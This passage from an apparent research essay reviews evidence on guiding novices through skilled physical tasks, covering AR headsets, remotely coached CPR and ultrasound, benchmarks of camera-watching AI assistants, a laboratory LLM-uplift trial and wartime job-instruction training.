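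Many of the participants were students, who may follow written or pictorial instructions more easily than the average new factory worker. The naval technicians and Spanish apprentices are a better guide, and AR helped them less, and less consistently. Of these jobs, windshield repair is the closest to the skilled handwork that worried Collins and other writers on tacit knowledge. Even the best group of windshield repairers averaged only about 19 points out of 25, and Gürerk and colleagues give no score for an experienced repairer to compare this with.

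### Headsets in industry

Boeing began a pilot project on AR for assembling bundles of aircraft wire in 1990, according to Tang. AR Insider's *Case Study Boeing Streamlines Aircraft Assembly with AR* (2022) counted 15 Boeing sites where workers used AR for wiring, installing equipment racks and inspecting automated drilling. *Eliminating preventable deaths* (2024), by AREA, an industry alliance that promotes AR, says that the share of work passing inspection the first time rose from 50 to 97 percent when Boeing electricians, who were not novices, wore the HoloLens. The case study describes no comparison group. It also attributes the benefits to electricians no longer having to climb out of a cramped space to look at the drawings, much as the students could carry their tablets to the parts bins.

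Elsewhere, AR headsets have remained closer to the trial stage, while large numbers of warehouse workers use simpler headsets that give only spoken instructions. *Augmented reality transforms Army maintenance and training* (Savage, 2026) reported that mechanics at Fort Bliss, Texas, were still testing a headset for maintenance in April 2026. Microsoft stopped producing the HoloLens, which had been the standard device for much of this research, in 2024.

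The experiments suggest several reasons for the slow progress. People who wore the HoloLens for the wing task wanted a more comfortable headset and images that lined up better with the real parts. Experienced workers gain little from AR, and Greunke and colleagues warned that the Navy would need to win over its senior people before introducing it. If a tablet removes most of the errors, a company has less reason to buy a headset.

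Preparing the instructions also takes work. For the windshield repair alone, Gürerk and colleagues filmed the whole process, divided it into screens of three to five lines, and had an expert check them by carrying out a repair with the glasses. A factory that often changes its products would have to keep doing this. A capable AI could make a large difference even if it taught people no better than existing instructions, because it could write the steps for a new job as soon as someone needed them.

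## Novices guided by a human expert at a distance

A human expert on a telephone or video link can respond to what is happening, unlike instructions written in advance. Experts have guided untrained people in treating cardiac arrests, performing ultrasound scans in orbit and landing planes after the pilot collapsed. These cases come closest to an AI directing a worker through an earpiece, because the guide already has expert judgment and the only remaining difficulty is conveying it to the novice. Even a much more capable AI would have to rely on the same speech and pictures.

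### Chest compressions over the phone

When a person's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 percent with each minute without treatment. Ambulance dispatchers therefore coach callers through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which the caller presses hard and fast on the patient's chest. The dispatcher cannot see what is happening on an ordinary call.

*A randomized controlled simulation trial comparing video-assisted with telephone-assisted and unassisted cardiopulmonary* (Szöllősi, Horváth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dispatchers coach chest compressions better when they can see the rescuer. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Hungarian students to a dispatcher on video, a dispatcher on the phone, or no coaching. Each student did two minutes of compressions on a manikin that measured the compressions. The software failed to record three students, so the results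 cover 147.

| | Video | Phone | No coaching | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth (mm) | 41.8 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 50–60 |
| Compressions per minute | 100.9 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 100–120 |
| Hands in the right place at the end | 96% | 57% | 71% | |
| Seconds before the first compression | 77.5 | 86.1 | 31.3 | |

Only 52 percent of the video group had their hands in the right place at the start, but the dispatcher could see and correct the mistake, and nearly all had it right by the end. The phone group did not improve. Video also brought the compression rate up to the guideline but made no statistically significant difference to depth, and all three groups pressed too shallowly on average. Only five of the 50 students on video got everything right, compared with two on the phone and one without coaching.

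Eighty-eight percent of these students had taken some first-aid training, so most were not complete novices. That probably explains why the uncoached group could start so quickly, while listening to a dispatcher took the others 46 seconds or more.

Callers giving CPR have little idea what pressing down five centimeters feels like, and dispatchers watching by video have to judge the depth from a small picture. In the simulations in *Dispatcher Self-assessment and Attitude Toward Video Assistance as a New Tool*, about 60 percent of dispatchers strongly agreed that video let them see errors in depth, yet fewer than half of the volunteers they coached pressed to the right depth on average. Nearly all the dispatchers strongly agreed that they could see errors in rate, but only a third of the volunteers kept to the right rate. *Quality of dispatch‐assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers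 following a standard protocol*, a Japanese simulation study, suggests that telling callers to push hard, or to press down five centimeters, may not be enough. Dispatchers may have to keep urging them to push harder.

Even poor compressions can save lives. *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival* (Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 observational studies of real emergencies. In the four that followed patients until they left the hospital, the median rate of survival without severe brain damage was 7.0 percent when a dispatcher had coached a bystander, 7.5 percent when bystanders had started CPR on their own, and 4.4 percent when nobody had done CPR. Callers were also fairly willing to act, as instructions led to CPR in a median of 70 percent of attempts.

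Bystanders who start CPR unprompted are probably better trained, and they start sooner, so comparing them with coached bystanders does not isolate the effect of coaching. The two largest studies also disagree. After adjustment for differences between patients, outcomes were much worse with coached CPR than with uncoached CPR in Japan, but slightly better in Korea. Eberhard and colleagues note that coached CPR rarely meets the guidelines in simulations but may be about as good as CPR by a trained bystander. Phone coaching may therefore be able to replace a first-aid course, which sets a much lower standard than paramedic training.

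Video may help real patients more than the manikin trials suggest. *Outcomes of audio-instructed and video-instructed dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* combines two clinical trials in which 16.0 percent of patients survived in good neurological condition with video coaching, compared with 6.3 percent with audio. Better hand placement alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Callers who managed to set up a video link may have had other advantages, such as a second person to hold the phone. In the Hungarian trial, a member of the research team held the phone.

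Novices had the same difficulty with force in a very small test of bleeding control. In *Smarter faster just-in-time hemorrhage control*, a drone delivered a first-aid kit to three volunteers who had never used one. None of them could get a video link to work, but all three used everything in the kit by following a mentor's voice. They had the most trouble tightening the tourniquet enough and packing gauze properly into the wound.

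### Ultrasound scans guided from the ground

An ultrasound picture depends on exactly where the operator holds the probe and how they tilt it, which normally takes a lot of practice to learn. *Real-time Remote Expert-guided Echocardiography by Medical Students* notes that people in Canada must do at least 150 heart scans before working independently.

The International Space Station has an ultrasound machine but nobody trained to use it. Astronauts get about three hours of familiarization before the flight, according to *Systematic review of the use of ultrasound for venous assessment*. During a scan, a specialist on the ground tells the astronaut where to place the probe, how to angle it and which settings to use, as described in *Augmented reality-based software (Echo-QR) for guiding the echographic probe*. The specialist watches the ultrasound picture throughout. *Low Earth Orbit Communication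 Satellites* says that people doubted the idea at first, but astronauts have since obtained images good enough for diagnosis. Each scan takes 20 to 50 minutes, according to *Ultrasound Biomicroscopy as a Novel, Potential Modality*. Crew time is so scarce that astronauts have also scanned themselves under guidance, according to *Patient Self-Performed Point-of-Care Ultrasound*.

Astronauts are unusually capable, so a trial with ordinary students is more relevant to AI-directed labor. In *Feasibility Evaluation of Commercially Available Video Conferencing Devices*, Ramsingh, Ma and colleagues (2019) recruited 21 undergraduates with no ultrasound experience. The students got an eight-minute lesson on the equipment and a sheet of sample pictures. An anesthesiologist in another room then guided them through scans of the heart, lungs and abdomen. He saw the patient through the student's smart glasses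 and the ultrasound screen through a phone.

The three scans together took 8.5 minutes on average. Pictures were good enough to interpret in 90 percent of the heart scans, 95 percent of the lung scans and 87 percent of the abdominal scans, and a second specialist who judged the recordings separately agreed with every rating. This is a high success rate for people with eight minutes of training. However, every student scanned the same healthy young man, and a picture good enough to interpret can still be worse than an expert's. The experiment also had no unguided group, although Ramsingh and colleagues had assumed when planning it that 40 percent of unguided attempts would succeed.

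In *Offshore telementored ultrasound*, a nurse on an offshore installation did similarly well with guidance from an expert onshore. The study found that 96 percent of the clips from one set of views and 79 percent from another were usable, and the longer set took just over four minutes.

A guided novice does not match a specialist on every scan. The review of vein scans in space concluded that voice guidance alone fell short of the standard on Earth, even for astronauts with adequate training in handling the probe. It called for either a qualified operator on board or a motorized probe. With the latter, the astronaut only holds the device in the right place, while the specialist on the ground uses the motor to control its angle, which is the hardest part of the movement.

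### Surgery and field repair

Remote mentoring is well established in surgery, but nearly always for people who can already operate. *From the operating room to the cloud* cites a synthesis of 66 studies, which concluded that remote mentoring is about as safe and effective as having the mentor in the room. This is good evidence that a mentor can teach by video, but little evidence about whether video guidance can replace the learner's training. In the trial *Smart glasses-assisted telementoring in inguinal hernia repair*, every mentor had already taught the trainee in person.

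Rojas-Muñoz, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of an augmented reality platform for austere surgical telementoring*, came closer to testing novices. They had first responders cut into the front of a patient simulator's neck to insert a breathing tube, a procedure some had never practiced. Each person did it twice, amid smoke and the sound of gunfire. One time, a surgeon advised them over a speakerphone. The other time, they also wore a headset that let the surgeon see the work and draw on their view of the patient.

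With the headset, 89 percent of responders met the critical criteria for the procedure, compared with 63 percent with voice alone. Their overall rating was 81 out of 100 with the headset and 74 without it. The procedure took about four and a half minutes either way, although the surgeons spent nearly twice as long giving guidance when they could see. They used the view to correct each responder about four times. The two steps that clearly improved both depended on fine visual detail, such as how much air the responder had put into the cuff around the tube. Steadying the larynx and making the cut did not clearly improve. Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the responders already knowing how to do those steps. The trial had no unguided group and no expert doing the same procedure, so it mainly measures how much it helps the guide to see.

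Sight and speech may not be enough for more delicate operations. In *Dynamic Augmented Reality Cues for Telementoring in Laparoscopic Surgery*, Padhan, Hamza and colleagues (2026) regard voice and fixed marks on a screen as inadequate for showing how an instrument should move against tissue, so they tested moving overlays that demonstrate the motion.

Machinery repairs allow much more time. The Arizona Daily Star reported that in early 2023, Ukrainian soldiers with broken American weapons were calling a team at a base in Poland. The two sides used phones, tablets and encrypted chat, usually with an interpreter. According to The Gazette's *How to fix a howitzer*, American officials estimated that the Ukrainians did the repair themselves 99 percent of the time. This is the program's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how well the repairs held up. The callers included repair depot workers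 and troops who used the weapons every day, so they were not beginners.

By 2024, according to Defense News' *How the US Army is helping Ukraine with front line repairs* (2024), the team in Poland kept the same equipment in its tents as the Ukrainians were repairing, and a repair could take anywhere from hours to weeks. On that timescale, the delay from an interpreter hardly matters. The US Army has since adopted the method for its own units. In the US Army's *Tele-Maintenance at the Tactical Edge*, the mechanics on site can already do the manual work, and the distant experts mostly help them find the cause of a fault and decide whether to repair a part or make a new one.

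### Talking a passenger down

In June 1998, the pilot of a small Cessna collapsed five minutes after leaving Muncie, Indiana. His 81-year-old passenger had never flown a plane. Auer recounts in *The Effectiveness of a Pinch Hitter Video in Helping Non-Pilots Survive* how another pilot heard the passenger's call for help and flew alongside. The second pilot could see the Cessna but not its instruments. He had the passenger practice climbs, descents and turns, then make three practice approaches, each lower than the last. On the fourth approach, the passenger landed on the centerline. The nosewheel collapsed, but he was unhurt.

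Several other passengers have landed light aircraft with help over the radio, including one in Florida in 2022. Successes like these make the news, so they are poor evidence of how often the method works. Auer's own experiment gives some idea of what happens without guidance. He put 13 students with no flight training into a light-aircraft simulator. The pilot pretended to have a heart attack, and nobody gave the students any further help. About half had watched a 45-minute training video, which made no difference to survival. Because they had misused the throttle or left it alone, those who crashed touched down at an average of 113 knots instead of the recommended 70. A guide could have corrected this with one sentence over the radio, but none of the students managed to work it.

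Nobody is known to have talked an untrained person through landing a large airliner. *Confessions of a flight simulator pilot* (Miller, 2023) describes four non-pilots attempting it in a simulator at the University of North Dakota, with a mock air traffic controller and an instructor who played an airline pilot and tried to help. Two of the four switched off the autopilot and went into a fatal dive. Another, Miller, flew around aimlessly for 45 minutes. The fourth reached the airport but could not bring herself to land.

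The instructors then coached participants through another attempt from the final approach. One participant who had crashed made a good landing, and Miller landed on the runway but veered off it at nearly 70 miles an hour. Traveller's *Could a passenger land a commercial aircraft?* describes two television presenters who landed in another simulator with a pilot talking them through it. A coached novice can apparently sometimes manage the landing itself, at least when no lives are at stake. The more serious danger was a single wrong action earlier in the flight, which no advice could undo. In ordinary flight training, the instructor demonstrates each maneuver before the student attempts it, according to The Conversation's *Almost half the men surveyed think they could land a passenger plane*. Someone coaching by radio cannot demonstrate maneuvers or take over the controls.

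### Which tasks suit a remote guide

Remote guidance worked best when the guide could see the result of each movement before it did any harm. Ultrasound is close to ideal, because the guide sees the same picture as an expert operator, and a badly placed probe wastes only time. The novice can keep moving the probe until the guide is satisfied. Work on howitzers can wait even longer. Landing a plane is fast and dangerous, but the passenger in Indiana could practice most of it and abandon three approaches before he had to commit to landing.

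Guides had much more trouble with force, such as that needed for deep enough compressions or a tight enough tourniquet, because they could neither see nor feel it. They would have the same trouble with much work in factories and on building sites, where people have to press, tighten and pull by the right amount.

Some of these failures are due to the human guide, and an AI could avoid them. The manikin measured depth to the millimeter, but the Hungarian dispatchers had to judge it by eye. An AI that received the measurement could tell a rescuer to press a centimeter deeper, which would help as the connected torque wrench does. It could also track every compression, whereas the dispatchers counted aloud for ten seconds in every 30. It could watch several cameras at once, which should help because a fixed camera plus the live ultrasound picture has worked better than a smartphone call.

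With AI, the number of guides would also no longer be a constraint. The American repair team was growing from just over 50 people to 150 to keep up with demand, according to The Independent's *How to fix a howitzer*, a version of the same news story. Copies of an AI could give every worker a guide that speaks their language.

Software can already do part of the guide's job in ultrasound. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, operators produced acceptable trauma scans 84 percent of the time with AI guidance and 68 percent without it, although the guidance slowed them down at first. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients had one heart scan from a novice with AI guidance and another from an expert. Cardiologists who did not know who had done each scan could assess the heart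 about equally well from either one.

Better guidance doesn't help a rescuer who isn't strong enough. Guidelines recommend that rescuers change places every two minutes during CPR, because chest compressions tire even people who know how to do them. Fear can also make instructions harder to follow. All four non-pilots in North Dakota tended to steer upward, away from the ground, even though they knew they were in a simulator. An AI could call in a second rescuer when the first gets tired, but a frightened passenger flying an airliner has no one to take over.

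## Trials of AI assistants that watch and talk through a task

A human guide on a video link watches the work, notices when it goes wrong and speaks up in time to help. To direct large numbers of workers, AI would have to do all of this without a human guide. The software that helped novices take ultrasound scans did a narrow version of this job. Researchers are now trying to build assistants that can follow many different tasks through a camera on the user's head.

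### How an assistant corrects a mistake

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models as coaches on thousands of cases. In one, someone making a pizza in a mug reaches for salsa, although the recipe calls for marinara sauce. To prevent the mistake, an assistant has to complete five stages while the person's hand is still moving.

The assistant first has to work out which step the person has reached, because if it gets this wrong, its later advice will be about the wrong step too. It compares frames from the video with the list of steps and a record of what has happened so far. A single frame is often not enough. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for a cleanroom, a dust-controlled room for making microscopic devices, where one frame may not show whether a person is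 putting a silicon wafer into a machine or taking it out. One part of the system therefore describes each frame without guessing at intentions, and another compares the recent descriptions with the written procedure.

The assistant then has to detect the mistake, which it cannot do until the mistake is visible. The benchmark *DIVE* (2026) therefore marks the earliest moment when each mistake can be seen. Software that checks the video every five seconds, as in some of the tests below, can add almost five seconds of delay. A mistake the camera cannot show, such as pressing too lightly, may go unnoticed.

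The assistant must then decide whether to speak. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of human instructors and found no simple rule for this. When people had read the recipe beforehand, only 13 percent of the steps they completed called for a comment from the instructor, compared with 66 percent when they depended on the instructor for each step. Speaking too often is a problem because, as *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) notes, people become less likely to act on alerts after a series of false ones.

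The assistant also has to keep its corrections short enough to be useful. Zhao and colleagues' system began its relevant answers a little over a second after users stopped talking, but a sentence takes time to say. *EgoVoice* (2026), which tests spoken assistance, includes examples of advice that ended too late and advice about the wrong step.

Finally, the assistant has to confirm that the person has corrected the mistake. If it assumes so, it may give the next instruction too early. Asking the user to confirm is safer but interrupts the work. In the *Generative Tutorial* (2026) experiment, one participant had trouble making the confirmation gesture while holding flowers.

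Small failure rates compound over the five stages of the loop. If each stage worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 59 percent of mistakes would end in a confirmed correction.

### From DARPA's kitchen tests to general models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set out to build an AI assistant in its Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance program. The program's manager, Bruce Draper, said the assistant should recognize what a person is doing, know how to do the task, guide them through it and warn them about mistakes (DARPA, 2021). The intended users included mechanics who had to repair more kinds of machines and medics who had to perform more procedures, according to DARPA's *Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance*.

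MIT Lincoln Laboratory first asked the teams to prepare their prototypes for three kitchen tasks: making pinwheels, brewing pour-over coffee and microwaving a mug cake. Its evaluators judged how well each prototype detected human errors, how well it functioned and what it was like to use. DARPA's *A New Generation of AI Assistants* (2023) presents the recipes as a stand-in for unfamiliar tasks. The recipes do require a person to follow steps in order, but they involve few of the hazards or hidden faults found in a helicopter.

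*HoloAssist* (2023) provides 166 hours of video in which one person does a physical task while an instructor elsewhere watches through the person's headset and talks them through it. An AI assistant would need to have this kind of conversation. Researchers still use the collection, which supplied about two-thirds of the videos in GuideMe.

The software has changed more than the recordings. Researchers now often start with a general model that already understands video and language, such as Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen, and give it the steps of the task as text. Newer benchmarks also test more deliberately what the model does when something goes wrong. *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added timed instructions and mistake alerts to 94 hours of cooking videos. *IndEgo* (2025) tests models on industrial work, including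 whether they notice that a worker has opened a trolley's hatch on only one side.

In all of these benchmarks, the person in the video cannot hear the model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare their setup to a simulation in which the person never reacts. The scores therefore measure the model's answers and do not directly show whether anyone would have done the task better with its help. They also leave the last stage of the loop, the person's response to a correction, largely untested.

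### Recognizing steps and mistakes

Models can find the boundaries between steps fairly well in recordings of face-to-face teaching, according to *EgoInstruct* (2025). Naming an action as it happens is harder. In *EgoSAT* (2026), a Gemini Pro model got both the verb and the object right in only 4.6 percent of 672 cases. Because the test accepted only exact matches, a reasonable synonym could count as wrong, so the result probably understates what the model recognized.

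GuideMe tests the whole response. Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 out of 100 for giving ordinary instructions, 20 for pointing out errors and 23 for explaining corrections. In the pizza example, GPT-5.2 told the person to add pizza sauce, Gemini 3.1 Pro named marinara but did not warn about the salsa, and a small Qwen model told the person to put the pizza in the microwave.

The published figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro missed about a third of the moments when it should have spoken and interrupted at about half of the moments when it should have kept quiet. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed far fewer, but it interrupted at more than 80 percent of the moments when it should have kept quiet. Newer models now exist, but one that mainly talks more would not solve the problem.

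Some benchmarks also give credit for the wrong thing, as Chen found by testing a timer that doesn't use the video. The timer announces a mistake 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. Chen compared it with AI models on Ego-MC-Bench, a cooking benchmark, using two measures. One is the share of correctly performed steps that a model confirms within 15 seconds of their end without first raising a false alarm. The other is a mistake score from 0 to 1, which is high only if a model catches most mistakes and most of its alarms are right.

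| Method | Correct steps confirmed in time | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|
| Timer with an alarm at 25 seconds | 0% | 0.373 |
| Best rule for confirming steps without video | 56.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| Small Qwen model trained partly on invented mistakes | 37.1% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, with no special training | 37.9% | 0.324 |
| Chen's small model, average of four versions | 59.0% | 0.246 |

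The timer has the best mistake score in the table because the benchmark counts an alarm as correct if it comes within 15 seconds of the marked time, and in a related cooking benchmark 91 percent of the alerts fall exactly at the end of a step. But the timer never confirms a step in time, which makes it useless as a coach, so a fair comparison has to consider both columns. Of the AI models in the table, only Qwen3.8-Max and Chen's model beat every combination of the two scores that Chen could get without using the video.

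False alarms do much of the damage. The software asks the model every five seconds whether something has gone wrong, and one wrong alarm spoils the step. If the chance of a false alarm at each check is $p$ and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model had a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm at each check, it would raise at least one during 46 percent of steps that last a minute. In practice, false alarms are less evenly spread. One small Qwen model usually raised its first false alarm at the first check, before the person had much chance to make a mistake. Qwen3.8-Max raised false alarms on 53 percent of correctly performed steps.

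Chen's remedy was to train a small model on 209 cooking videos, which took 15 hours on a graphics processor. He paired moments from the same recording that were equally far into a step but called for different answers, so the model had to rely on the video rather than elapsed time to tell them apart. Given such pairs from new recordings, it recognized which step was finished at least 90 percent of the time, but it did worse on mistakes, at 75 to 77 percent. The training took fairly little computing, so some of the weakness in today's general models probably reflects a lack of suitable training.

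Longer tasks remain harder. In *Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya and Mahajan, 2026), the small Qwen model trained partly on invented mistakes scores 37.1 percent on single steps but only 19.7 percent when it has to follow whole recipes. GuideMe shows a similar problem. Its standard test gives a model the correct record of the conversation so far. When Gemini 3 Pro had to rely on its own earlier remarks instead, the share of all tested moments at which it wrongly stayed silent rose from 23 to 36 percent.

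### Knowing when to speak

Human instructors time their comments much better than AI models do. Zhao and colleagues tested several systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google documented in September 2026. For each comment an instructor needed to make unprompted, the researchers marked the period in which it would still help. A system got up to one point for making the right comment within that period and nothing if it missed it.

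Human instructors averaged 0.92 on one set of recordings and 0.88 on the other, while no AI system reached 0.07 on either. The models did somewhat better when a user asked a question, because the question showed when an answer was needed and often what it should be about.

The comparison favors the humans, because Zhao and colleagues derived the correct answers from what those same instructors had said. A model would get no credit for a useful comment that the instructor happened not to make. The test also helps the models by giving them the true history of the conversation and written information about the task. Neither bias is likely to account for most of such a large gap.

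Zhao and colleagues then gave the models help in stages. When they told Gemini exactly when to speak, its score for unprompted comments on the first set of recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened, the score rose to 0.35. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in noticing when to speak, but even with this help Gemini often gave advice that was wrong or late.

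One version of Zhao and colleagues' own system made about 15 unprompted comments a minute, while the selective version made about one. The more talkative version caught more of the right moments to speak, but more than 60 percent of its comments repeated something it had already said. A worker might tolerate this for a few minutes while making coffee, but probably not for a whole shift.

### Novices with chatbots in a laboratory

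*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice made people better at physical work. The trial arose from concern that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, might help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. It ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

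The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Most participants were undergraduates, and everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

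Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five biology tasks, with goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether a person completed all three tasks in the core sequence.

Four people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be chance. The LLM group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full comparison. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. People with LLMs also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average.

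So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had little power to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them. After seeing the results, they combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a modest harm to a large benefit. A separate analysis of partial progress was more favorable, as people with LLMs were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

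The trial may understate what later systems can do. The models dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. More importantly for AI-directed labor, the chatbot answered only when asked, so participants had to notice and describe problems themselves, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the work should look like. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture. An assistant watching through a camera could have pointed out mistakes the person missed and decided what the person should do next. Hong and colleagues suggest that AR or better ways of prompting might help novices more.

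Even so, the trial suggests that people don't easily gain an AI's expertise by consulting it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology problems on a computer, and access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the benefit was clear on the computer problems and small and uncertain in the laboratory.

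The models' knowledge was part of the problem. In one task, they often gave wrong technical details, and participants who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better models could close this knowledge gap. Other results point to the transfer gap. People who used the LLMs more did not succeed more often at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, much as Collins's laser builders needed to visit a working laser. An AI could also show a video, so this objection applies more to typed advice than to AI guidance in general.

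However, more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, although the researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge was less of a barrier in this task than experts thought, which left less room for an AI to help.

### Trials with people wearing cameras

A few trials have given people headsets with newer assistants and measured how well the wearers did. The cleanroom assistant described by Lin and colleagues comes closest to AI-directed labor. Its headset films the work and tracks the wearer's hands and eyes. Experts first recorded themselves doing each procedure, and the system used the recordings and the written steps to guide novices.

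Novices with only the equipment manual often did steps in the wrong order or failed to finish. Novices using the assistant etched wafers as productively as a typical experienced user. They also spread a liquid coating to a thickness within the target range on the first attempt, while novices without the assistant could not complete that procedure. The assistant immediately warned of wrong settings when someone entered 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds. It recognized four types of mistakes that the researchers had chosen in advance with an average accuracy of 96 percent.

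This result is much better than general benchmarks would suggest, probably in large part because of the preparation. The assistant had detailed procedures and expert recordings for known machines in a known room. General models given the same video often lost track of the current step. Much of the work was also choosing settings and doing things in order, while the machine carried out the delicate part.

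The assistant's developers, who include employees of a technology company, ran the cleanroom comparison themselves. They compared the assistant with a manual rather than with a well-written checklist, which may have been all the novices in the naval wiring experiment needed. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from an AI watching the work.

Trials of everyday tasks have been less impressive. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes a study of the assistant Satori in which 16 people did tasks such as arranging flowers and setting up a game console. The study mostly measured their opinions of the content and timing of the guidance. Hand movements that Satori missed led to errors and repeated requests for confirmation. Another assistant in the survey reduced frustration but did not make people significantly faster.

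The Generative Tutorial experiment also measured how people performed. Its 24 participants followed AI-generated instructions for a fixed procedure, but it did not test whether the system could adapt when someone departed from the plan. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) instead compares smart-glasses assistants by having independent raters judge recordings of them. This avoids penalizing an assistant for a poor network connection, but it measures the assistant's answers, not how well a person works with it over time.

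The ultrasound trials provide stronger evidence, but their software could judge each movement from the ultrasound image. An assistant for a building site or a repair shop would rarely have such a direct signal. It would have to infer whether a part was tight or a joint was sound from a moving camera, often with the worker's hands in the way.

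## Training novices for American war production, 1940 to 1945

Trials of AI assistants have so far been small. Shulman's precedent for a whole country depending on novices is the Second World War, when American shipyards and factories hired millions of people with no industrial experience. Human instructors, planners and designers did the work that AI would do in his scenario.

Skilled workers ran short before the United States entered the war. *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History* quotes a March 1939 letter in which the commandant of the Brooklyn navy yard called the supply of skilled tradesmen "about exhausted on the entire Atlantic coast". According to a 1941 article on the Social Security Administration's website, aircraft companies expected to need 108,000 workers between May and October of that year, and private shipyards at least 98,000. In the scarce trades, employers expected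 to need 28,000 machinists and 12,000 arc welders. But there were plenty of people to train, since about eight million Americans were unemployed in 1940.

### Splitting up a skilled job

In August 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry, a service that helped war contractors train people on the job. Its first assignment concerned lenses for military equipment, according to *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, which retells a 1946 report by the service's director, Channing Dooley. The country needed 350 more lens grinders, and mastering the trade took five years or more.

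The staff found that lens grinding involved twenty operations, only a few of which required precision. They proposed teaching newcomers the fourteen easier ones and keeping the experienced grinders for the rest. An experienced worker analyzed each of the fourteen and picked out its "key points", the few details that determined whether the operation succeeded.

Accounts differ on how much time this saved. AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs* reports that training fell from five years to under four months, while another retelling gives six weeks. Both figures overstate the saving, because the five-year training covered all twenty operations and the newcomers learned only fourteen.

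The number of experienced grinders also limited how far output could rise. If precision work had taken a share $s$ of their time, handing everything else to novices would let them finish at most $1/s$ times as many lenses. For a hypothetical $s$ of 30 percent, the limit is a little over three times as many. To go further, industry would have to train more experts or build machines for the precision steps. The same limit would apply to AI-directed labor wherever guided novices can do most of a job but not all of it.

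The service then put its advice in writing, in a November 1940 bulletin for experienced workers who had to train new ones. The bulletin was part of the Office of Production Management's *More Production Through Training* (1940). The staff expected companies to read it and do the training themselves, but soon concluded that printed principles were not enough and that supervisors needed practice in teaching.

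### The job instruction method

The War Manpower Commission's *Management and Skilled Supervision* (1944) describes the resulting course. Before teaching anyone, the supervisor decides how much skill the newcomer should have by what date, breaks the job down on paper, and arranges the tools and materials the way the worker should keep them. The lesson then has four steps.

1. *Prepare the worker.* Put the person at ease, find out what they already know, and have them stand or sit in the right position.
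2. *Present the operation.* Tell and show one important step at a time, stressing its key points, and cover no more than the person can master.
3. *Try out performance.* Have the person do the job while you correct mistakes, then do it again while explaining each key point to you.
4. *Follow up.* Let the person work alone, name someone they can ask for help, check often at first, and gradually stop coaching.

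Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* traces the steps to Charles Allen, a vocational instructor who used them in the First World War, when American shipyards needed about ten times as many workers.

The written breakdown is short. Trainers usually demonstrated it with the underwriters' knot, which electricians tied inside a lamp socket so that a tug on the cord would not pull the wires loose. A slightly simplified version of the sheet follows.

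| Important step | Key points |
|---|---|
| Untwist the cord and straighten the two wires | About six inches |
| Make a loop with the right-hand wire | In front of the main cord |
| Make a loop with the left-hand wire | Toward you, under the loose end of the other wire, behind the main cord |
| Put the end through the first loop | |
| Pull the knot tight | Ends even, knot snug |

The sheet omits whatever a beginner would get right anyway. It was also meant for the instructor. Purdue MEP, a program that still teaches the method to Indiana manufacturers, likewise treats the breakdown as a training guide, not a substitute for a company's full written standard.

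In the demonstration, the trainer first described the knot to a volunteer without showing it, then tied it for a volunteer without explaining it. Both approaches usually failed, and the trainer then taught the knot using all four steps. The lesson was staged and proves little, but it shows that the method relied on someone who could demonstrate the task by hand.

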